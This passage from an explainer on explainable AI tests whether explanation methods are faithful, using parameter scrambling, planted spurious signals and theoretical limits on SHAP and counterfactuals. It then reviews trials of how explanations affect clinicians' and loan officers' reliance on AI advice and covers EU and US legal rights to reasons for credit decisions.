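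In a separate survey, the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME with a small kernel width and SHAP gave the lender's applicant different numbers because LIME described the effect of small changes to the applicant's facts, while SHAP described the difference from a reference person. If the validator has set up both methods to answer the same question with the same reference group and they name different main factors, the result counts as a failure. The validator can often resolve the disagreement by changing each disputed fact and rerunning the network.

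Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are right, because some methods do nearly the same calculation. The 2023 paper *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A lender that did this would lose disagreement as a warning sign and would still need the other tests, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

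### Scramble the model

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps. They replaced the learned parameters of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output towards the image. After each step they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals.

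Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Guided Backpropagation works back through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation but discards negative values, and the result mostly traces the edges of objects. The researchers got very similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that doesn't use a trained model.

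Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. People could still make out the bird in one picture after several steps of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by size of effect stayed similar. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, almost immediately became unrelated to the originals. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture's outline appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned, and someone judging the maps by eye would have missed the change.

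The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work mostly agrees with these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to scrambling, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. Researchers still use the test on newer designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of an image model changed greatly after scrambling, and the researchers concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend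 on the parameters, and they could do so in a misleading way.

The lender can scramble its neural network in the same way. Boosted trees have no layers to scramble, so the validator would shuffle the outcomes among past borrowers and train the model again. The explanations fail the test if they barely change. SHAP and LIME will usually pass, because they work by running the model. The test is more revealing when a language model writes the reasons, since the language model could easily write "missed payments" for a network that has learned nothing.

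### Plant a flaw

The most demanding test is to deliberately build a faulty model and see whether its explanations reveal the fault. The lender could add a meaningless branch code to its records and edit them so that nearly all past borrowers with code 7 defaulted. The validator would then train a copy of the network on these records and confirm that switching an applicant's code to 7 raises the estimated risk of default. The explanation method misses the flaw if it leaves the code out of explanations for applicants with code 7, and it raises a false alarm if it includes the code when explaining a copy trained on records without the edits.

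Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report an experiment of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal moved more than 85% of other images into the matching category, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

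Feature attributions revealed the tag and the stripes to researchers who knew what to look for, but worked less well on the blur. When the researchers pretended not to know and examined only images without the planted signal, no method let them conclusively distinguish the faulty network from the clean one. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the signal in networks that ignored it.

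The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. None of the explanations helped people who were not warned of a flaw. Among people who were warned, only one method helped, and only when the flaw was visible. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020), also found that people failed to spot defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the predictions.

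Planted flaws are still useful for choosing between methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that one variant of integrated gradients looked the most promising for a model trained to rely on an object's surroundings. For the lender, a fair test includes a colleague who does not know there is a branch code to find, because a validator who planted the flaw will recognise it too easily.

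### What an explanation implies about other cases

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be a poor guide to what the model would do with anyone else. Suppose the lender had used this additive model instead of its eight-row table:

risk = 5 + 3I + 15D + 19M

I, D and M are 1 if the applicant has a low income, high debt or missed payments, and 0 otherwise. The applicant with all three facts gets a risk of 42% from both models. With a reference person who has none of the facts, the Shapley values are also the same: 3 for income, 15 for debt and 19 for missed payments. But the models disagree about what would happen if one fact were different:

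| Change to the applicant | Original model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42%, refuse | 42%, refuse |
| No missed payments | 14%, approve | 23%, refuse |
| No high debt | 17%, approve | 27%, refuse |
| No low income | 38%, refuse | 39%, refuse |

An applicant who has only the prediction and the Shapley values cannot tell which model the lender used, and so cannot tell whether a clean payment record would have been enough.

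Günther and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem, which they first published in August 2025 and revised in November 2026. They begin with all the models that the reader considers possible. F_predict is the set of those models that give this applicant the same prediction, and F_explain is the smaller set that also produce the same explanation. An explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other cases,

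Pr(F_explain allows fewer patterns of predictions on S than F_predict) > 0

The explanation has to narrow what the model could predict in other cases more than the prediction alone does. The Shapley values in the example meet this minimal standard because a share of 15 for debt rules out a model that ignores debt. With only eight kinds of applicant, this limits the possible tables.

Real models use amounts such as income, and can be far more complicated. For such models, the theorems give these conditions:

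| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Any decision tree, or any sum of one-input trees | The depth of the decision tree has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Any decision tree | The depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | (no such case among trees) | The model is a decision tree of any depth |
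| Gradient | Any differentiable function, meaning one with a definite slope everywhere | The slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Any decision tree or differentiable function | The tree's depth is limited, or the estimate can change only gradually and the reader also gets the estimate for the counterfactual |
| Counterfactual known to be the nearest | (no such case among these models) | The model is a decision tree of any depth or a differentiable function |

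The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's shares depend only on the average prediction and the predictions for people who have at least one exact value in common with the applicant. If the lender records income and debt precisely enough, no two applicants in a sample have a value in common. A tree of unlimited depth can then put each of the other applicants in a separate compartment and predict anything for them, while leaving this applicant's shares unchanged. A tree with a limited number of levels doesn't have enough compartments to do this.

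SHAP fails even for some additive models, even though it correctly recovers each input's contribution in them. If the income curve can jump without limit, knowing its height at £31,417 gives no information about its height at £31,418.

A counterfactual is much more useful when there is a limit on how fast the model's estimate can change. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that with an income of £45,000, the estimated risk would have been 17%. Alone, this tells the applicant only about an income of £45,000. If the lender can also guarantee that the estimate changes by no more than 1 percentage point per £1,000 of income, the applicant can conclude that any income from £42,000 to £48,000 would have put the estimate at or below the 20% cutoff, if nothing else changed.

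The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap), so collecting more does not get around them. But they only limit what a reader can conclude with certainty. Ordinary training may seldom produce a model with a separate compartment for each applicant, and someone who accepts probable conclusions could learn more. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future research.

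Their definition also counts any narrowing as informative, even a slight one. A tree limited to 30 levels can have over a billion endpoints. SHAP meets the definition for such a tree, but an applicant might learn almost nothing from its explanation. The researchers regard informativeness as a minimum requirement and do not claim that it makes an explanation useful.

### Why the shares can point the wrong way

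*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about more specific questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the prediction. The result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's share must depend only on that input's curve.

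The researchers showed that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can be sure of doing better than random guessing at these questions from the shares alone. Suppose an applicant differs from the reference person only in income. The reference person earns £20,000 and has a risk of 25%, while the applicant earns £40,000 and has a risk of 15%, so income gets a share of −10 points. That share depends only on the risks at these two incomes, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more than £40,000 would lower the risk further, leave it unchanged or raise it.

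For very small changes, a plain gradient is a better answer to this question than SHAP because it does not depend on a distant reference person. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different input values. The lender could try incomes from £40,000 to £60,000 in steps of £1,000 and show the applicant the 21 estimates. This simple procedure can outperform complicated attribution methods once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, but it requires access to the model, which applicants rarely have.

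### Replies in defence of imperfect explanations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts Rudin's point that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, but argues that it can still be worth having. To critics who dismiss such explanations as rationalisations that provide no real understanding, Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. This keeps the law simple enough to use, makes clear that the interactions hardly matter under many conditions, and draws attention to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Fleisher thinks LIME's weighted sum has similar advantages. It is simple, it gives unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and it focuses on the small changes that people are most likely to care about.

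This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation must match the model perfectly. But people can rely on the gas law because physicists know when it is accurate enough. A loan officer does not know this about a LIME explanation unless a validator has found out how well it fits the model and for which applicants. The theorems of Günther and colleagues suggest a similar need for outside knowledge, since the explanations become informative once the reader also knows a limit on the model's complexity. Fleisher defends such explanations in principle, but he concedes that current methods often disagree and lack robustness, and that successful uses may be rare for now.

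Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that an inexact explanation can still give a doctor functional understanding, meaning some ability to predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. They also note that doctors rely on human experts' explanations, which often do not match how the experts reached their judgments either. They would combine post hoc explanations with information about how developers built the system, what data they used and how reliable the system is.

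The comparison with human experts shows that critics sometimes set the standard too high, but not that any particular program meets a lower one. A validator can at least test functional understanding by asking doctors to predict the model's output for altered patient records, with and without the explanation, and counting the correct answers. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on coincidences and can encourage people to trust it too much, but they reject the idea that any single remedy should solve the whole problem of opacity. Some of the benefits they describe concern the quality of clinicians' decisions, which a test of the explanation alone cannot establish.

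### Uses that survive

Explanations remain useful for finding faults during development. If an explanation lists a suspicious factor, the builders can change that input, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes. Ruling out a false lead takes them a few minutes. Günther and colleagues accept using explanations for this purpose and for exploring data to find patterns worth investigating.

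A validator who already suspects a visible flaw can also use feature attribution to look for it. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest explaining the model's output on images that contain the suspected signal, for the category the signal is thought to favour. Because attributions also raise false alarms, the validator should then remove the signal and check whether the prediction changes.

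Counterfactuals for a single case also remain usable, since the lender can check them by running the model. To extend one to similar applicants, the lender needs either a known limit on how fast the estimate changes as the inputs change or a direct test. For the test, it could take 1,000 comparable applications with missed payments, remove the missed payments from each, and report how many the model would then approve.

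Explanations are least reliable for ruling out flaws that nobody has thought of. Even 500 sensible explanations cannot replace testing the network's predictions on new kinds of applicant.

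## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping anyone make a better decision. Suppose SHAP correctly attributes most of an applicant's estimated risk to missed payments and debt. A loan officer could see the same explanation for an applicant who will default and for one whose risk the model has overestimated, so it does not help the officer tell them apart. It may also make a mistaken refusal more convincing, because it gives reasons only for refusing.

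People can also miss what an explanation implies. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in which some heat maps showed that a model was relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the model's errors. Jabbour said there that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

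### Setting up the test

To find out whether explanations help, the lender can divide its officers at random into three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the model's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. All three groups work on the same past applications, whose outcomes the lender knows. The difference in decision quality between the two groups with advice is the effect of the explanation.

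The unaided group shows whether the advice is useful and how many of the model's mistakes people would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, about half of them with a language-model adviser. When the adviser's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Attributing every matching error to the adviser would have greatly overstated its influence, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

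A test of whether explanations improve decisions must include some wrong advice. Otherwise, anything that makes people follow the advice more often also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed people only correct advice, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

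Researchers can also give some users fake explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave doctors explanations made by shuffling the factors and their contributions, without warning them. If fake explanations change decisions as much as real ones do, users are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

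The main measures are accuracy, time per decision and two error rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Numerical estimates need a different definition. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, count reliance as appropriate when people rely on the model if its estimate is better than their own and don't if it is worse.

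### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose the officers consider 100 applications, and the network's advice to approve or refuse is right in 80 of them:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Agreement with the network | 84 | 92 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
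| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, the officers agree with the model in 8 more cases but make the same number of correct decisions. The 4 correct decisions they gain by following right advice more often are offset by the 4 they lose by following wrong advice more often. If each explanation takes two minutes to read, the officers spend more than three hours reading with no gain in accuracy.

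With only two options, an officer who rejects wrong advice must be right. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one, so a medical study has to count correct diagnoses directly. For two options, the effect of an explanation is:

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Here p is the proportion of advice that is right, a is the increase in the share of right advice that users follow, and b is the increase in the share of wrong advice that they follow. With the figures in the table, this gives 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0. If the network were right 90% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would add 2.5 percentage points to the officers' accuracy. If it were right 60% of the time, they would reduce it by 5 points.

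Twenty pieces of wrong advice are too few to measure one officer's over-reliance well, since accepting 12 of the 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The lender could include more wrong advice in the test, measure both error rates, and use the formula to calculate the effect at the network's real accuracy. It shouldn't include too much, because officers who notice frequent mistakes will trust the network less than they would at work.

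### Experiments before 2025

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight of them and found that in every one, the model alone would have been more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, which asked people to predict others' incomes, unaided people were right 65% of the time, the model 75%, and people with the model's help 73%. When a model is that much better than its users, explanations can raise accuracy simply by getting people to follow its advice more often.

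Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they could earn bonuses for accuracy. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right, were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that LIME picked out as important were right 88% of the time.

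Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence in the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. Explanations written by a human did not solve the problem, so poor automatic explanations cannot be the whole reason. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% over confidence alone when the model was wrong. Most participants found those reviews easy, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

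Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals. Their 457 hospital clinicians, from 13 American states, diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Each of them then received advice from a standard model on some cases and from a deliberately biased one on others, and half of them also saw heat maps:

| Advice from | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
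|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians with heat maps did slightly better in both rows, although people sometimes cite this trial as evidence that explanations increase over-reliance. But the heat maps helped very little. With the biased model, the estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 7.2. Even the top of that range would have made up less than two-thirds of the loss caused by the biased model.

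The harm from the biased model is an example of automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* defines as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. That review describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The result shows that wrong advice can badly mislead even experts, although so many errors after such a reliable start would be unusual in practice.

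*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences between average scores as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

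The relative ability of people and AI mattered much more. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

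### Language models as advisers

Unlike a list of factors, a language model's explanation can contain useful knowledge. A doctor may learn from it that a certain pattern on a scan is typical of a parasite, and so reach the right diagnosis, even if the model did not use that fact. An unfaithful explanation can therefore improve decisions, so a trial in which explanations improve decisions is not evidence that they are faithful.

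This may be one reason why the newest evidence is more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). This time, the advantage over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these findings exploratory. A trial that randomly assigns explanations to some users gives better evidence.

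Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran one with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
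|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best decisions, 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and catch errors. The last column supports this explanation only when reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than the diagnosis-only group mainly because they followed more of the right advice, and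 because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning made its diagnoses more accurate.

Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But on the cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison excludes the cases where the format most affected the advice. The trial is good evidence for using step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improves judgment. GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists, and it is far weaker than current models.

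Other trials test access to a language model, not the effect of its explanations. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

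In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, by contrast, doctors with the adviser included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it. The adviser gave brief reasons for its suggestions, but no group saw the suggestions without the reasons. The doctors without the adviser also had no reference materials, and one of the researchers works for the adviser's manufacturer.

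Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to half of the physicians. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

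It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where an analysis could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt its content. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

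### Differences between users and tasks

Explanations from language models seem riskiest for people who know little about the subject. A study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared laypeople with clinicians. AI assistance generally made both groups more accurate, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Language-model explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation.

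HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study in which clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, and participants often found vague or generic explanations more convincing than specific ones. Explanations also often made participants more confident in wrong answers, according to Digital Health Insights. An institution therefore cannot treat a user's confidence as a sign that an explanation has worked.

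Medical students fall between laypeople and physicians. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 students make 3,855 diagnoses and paid them for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The researchers emphasise the harm, but if these effects stayed the same, explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the advice was right more than about 52% of the time. At 80%, the gain would be about 2.5 points. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 novice students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

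Even people in the same job respond differently to explanations. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation that showed similar parts of earlier images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it because everyone went through the stages in the same order. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve.

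Reviews of medical studies also find mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The further increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

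Some of the positive results are what supporters of explanations hope for. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found cases where both the reader and the AI had been wrong and the reader switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation, apparently because it made them think again. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, users' confidence fell more after wrong predictions and rose more after right ones when the predictions came with an explanation, but the uncertainty was large.

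### Designs that change how people rely on advice

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make users record their own judgment before they see the advice. In the skin study, people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and others that slow people down, such as making them wait for the advice. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people rated the most effective ones lowest.

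Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Suppose the lender's officers decide first, and then follow 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12, but only 66 of the 80 right ones instead of 72. Over-reliance would fall, but by following 66 right recommendations and rejecting 12 wrong ones, the officers would make 78 correct decisions, 2 fewer than before.

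Another approach is to give explanations that users can check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggested answer easy to check. In a loan decision, a link from each missed payment to its source line would let the officer catch a mistaken record in seconds, but it would not let the officer check whether the network gives missed payments the right weight.

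Explanations can also show users evidence for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting the model's answer in one colour and words supporting the alternative in another. They also tried an adaptive version that showed the alternative only when the model's confidence was low. With the adaptive version, people agreed less with the model when it was unsure, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They may have become suspicious without being able to find the right answer. Fewer people found two-sided explanations useful.

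Radiologists in Spitzer's trial followed most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top of a list, so listing alternatives is not enough to prevent such errors. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from considering others. A more promising format might give the evidence for and against each diagnosis, but the trial did not test this.

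Showing the model's confidence takes less work than any of these designs, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues it worked as well as an explanation. It helps only if the confidence scores are accurate. A neural network's predictions with 90% confidence may be right much less often than that, so the researchers first adjusted the scores using separate data. The lender would have to do the same and check regularly that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

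Explanations and extra steps may also take time, although the measured increases vary. The clinicians in the ultrasound study spent 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the diagnostic adviser took 10.7% longer. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of how language models affect clinicians' time and found an average increase of 0.4 minutes, but the true effect could be anything from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost.

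Finally, an institution can divide the task between people and the model. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with a fixed division, too few to show a reliable benefit. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to people alone and to whichever performed better alone, people or AI, though this finding is exploratory too. For example, if a language model extracts the missed payments from an applicant's documents, the officer can concentrate on judging whether there was a good reason for them.

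## Giving reasons to the person affected by a decision

A loan applicant who accepts a refusal may want an explanation that shows what to change before applying again (recourse). An applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake may want one that helps them show the decision was wrong and get it overturned (contestability).

The applicant with all three facts in the lender's eight-row table has an estimated default risk of 42%, against a cutoff of 20%. For recourse, it helps the applicant to know that the estimate would have been 17% with lower debt. If the lender has the wrong debt on file, the applicant needs to see the recorded figure instead. Nobody can act on a counterfactual about race or age, so it is useless for planning, but it may be strong grounds for a complaint. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) conclude that no single counterfactual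 can be expected to serve both recourse and a complaint. They also note that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas in a dispute the lender may have reasons to hide its error.

Recourse is hard to provide, partly because a counterfactual describes different facts but not how to bring them about. Huang and Grote cite a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search instead for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model of how, for example, income affects savings. A lender may be able to predict default without having such a model. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that good recourse should also make the applicant more likely to repay. Someone who moves a debt to an account that the lender cannot see may get the loan without becoming a safer borrower.

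### Legal rights to an explanation

Several laws give a refused borrower a right to reasons, and they cover different decisions:

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the applicant can demand | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences | May 2018 |
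| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 August 2026 |
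| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All refusals of credit | The specific main reasons | The 1970s |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a company to make a significant decision by purely automated means only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, which normally include the right to involve a human, express a view and contest the decision.

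These rights would mean little if companies could avoid them by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a rough outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

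The judgment does not settle how much a loan officer must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. But a lender whose officers nearly always follow the model should not assume that their signatures take its decisions outside Article 22.

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the GDPR's current wording still applies.

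### What counts as a sufficient explanation

In the leading case on the content of an explanation, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that certain data about her had received "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

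The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their data the credit agency used. Its main purpose is to let the person express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must provide an explanation even if its model is complex.

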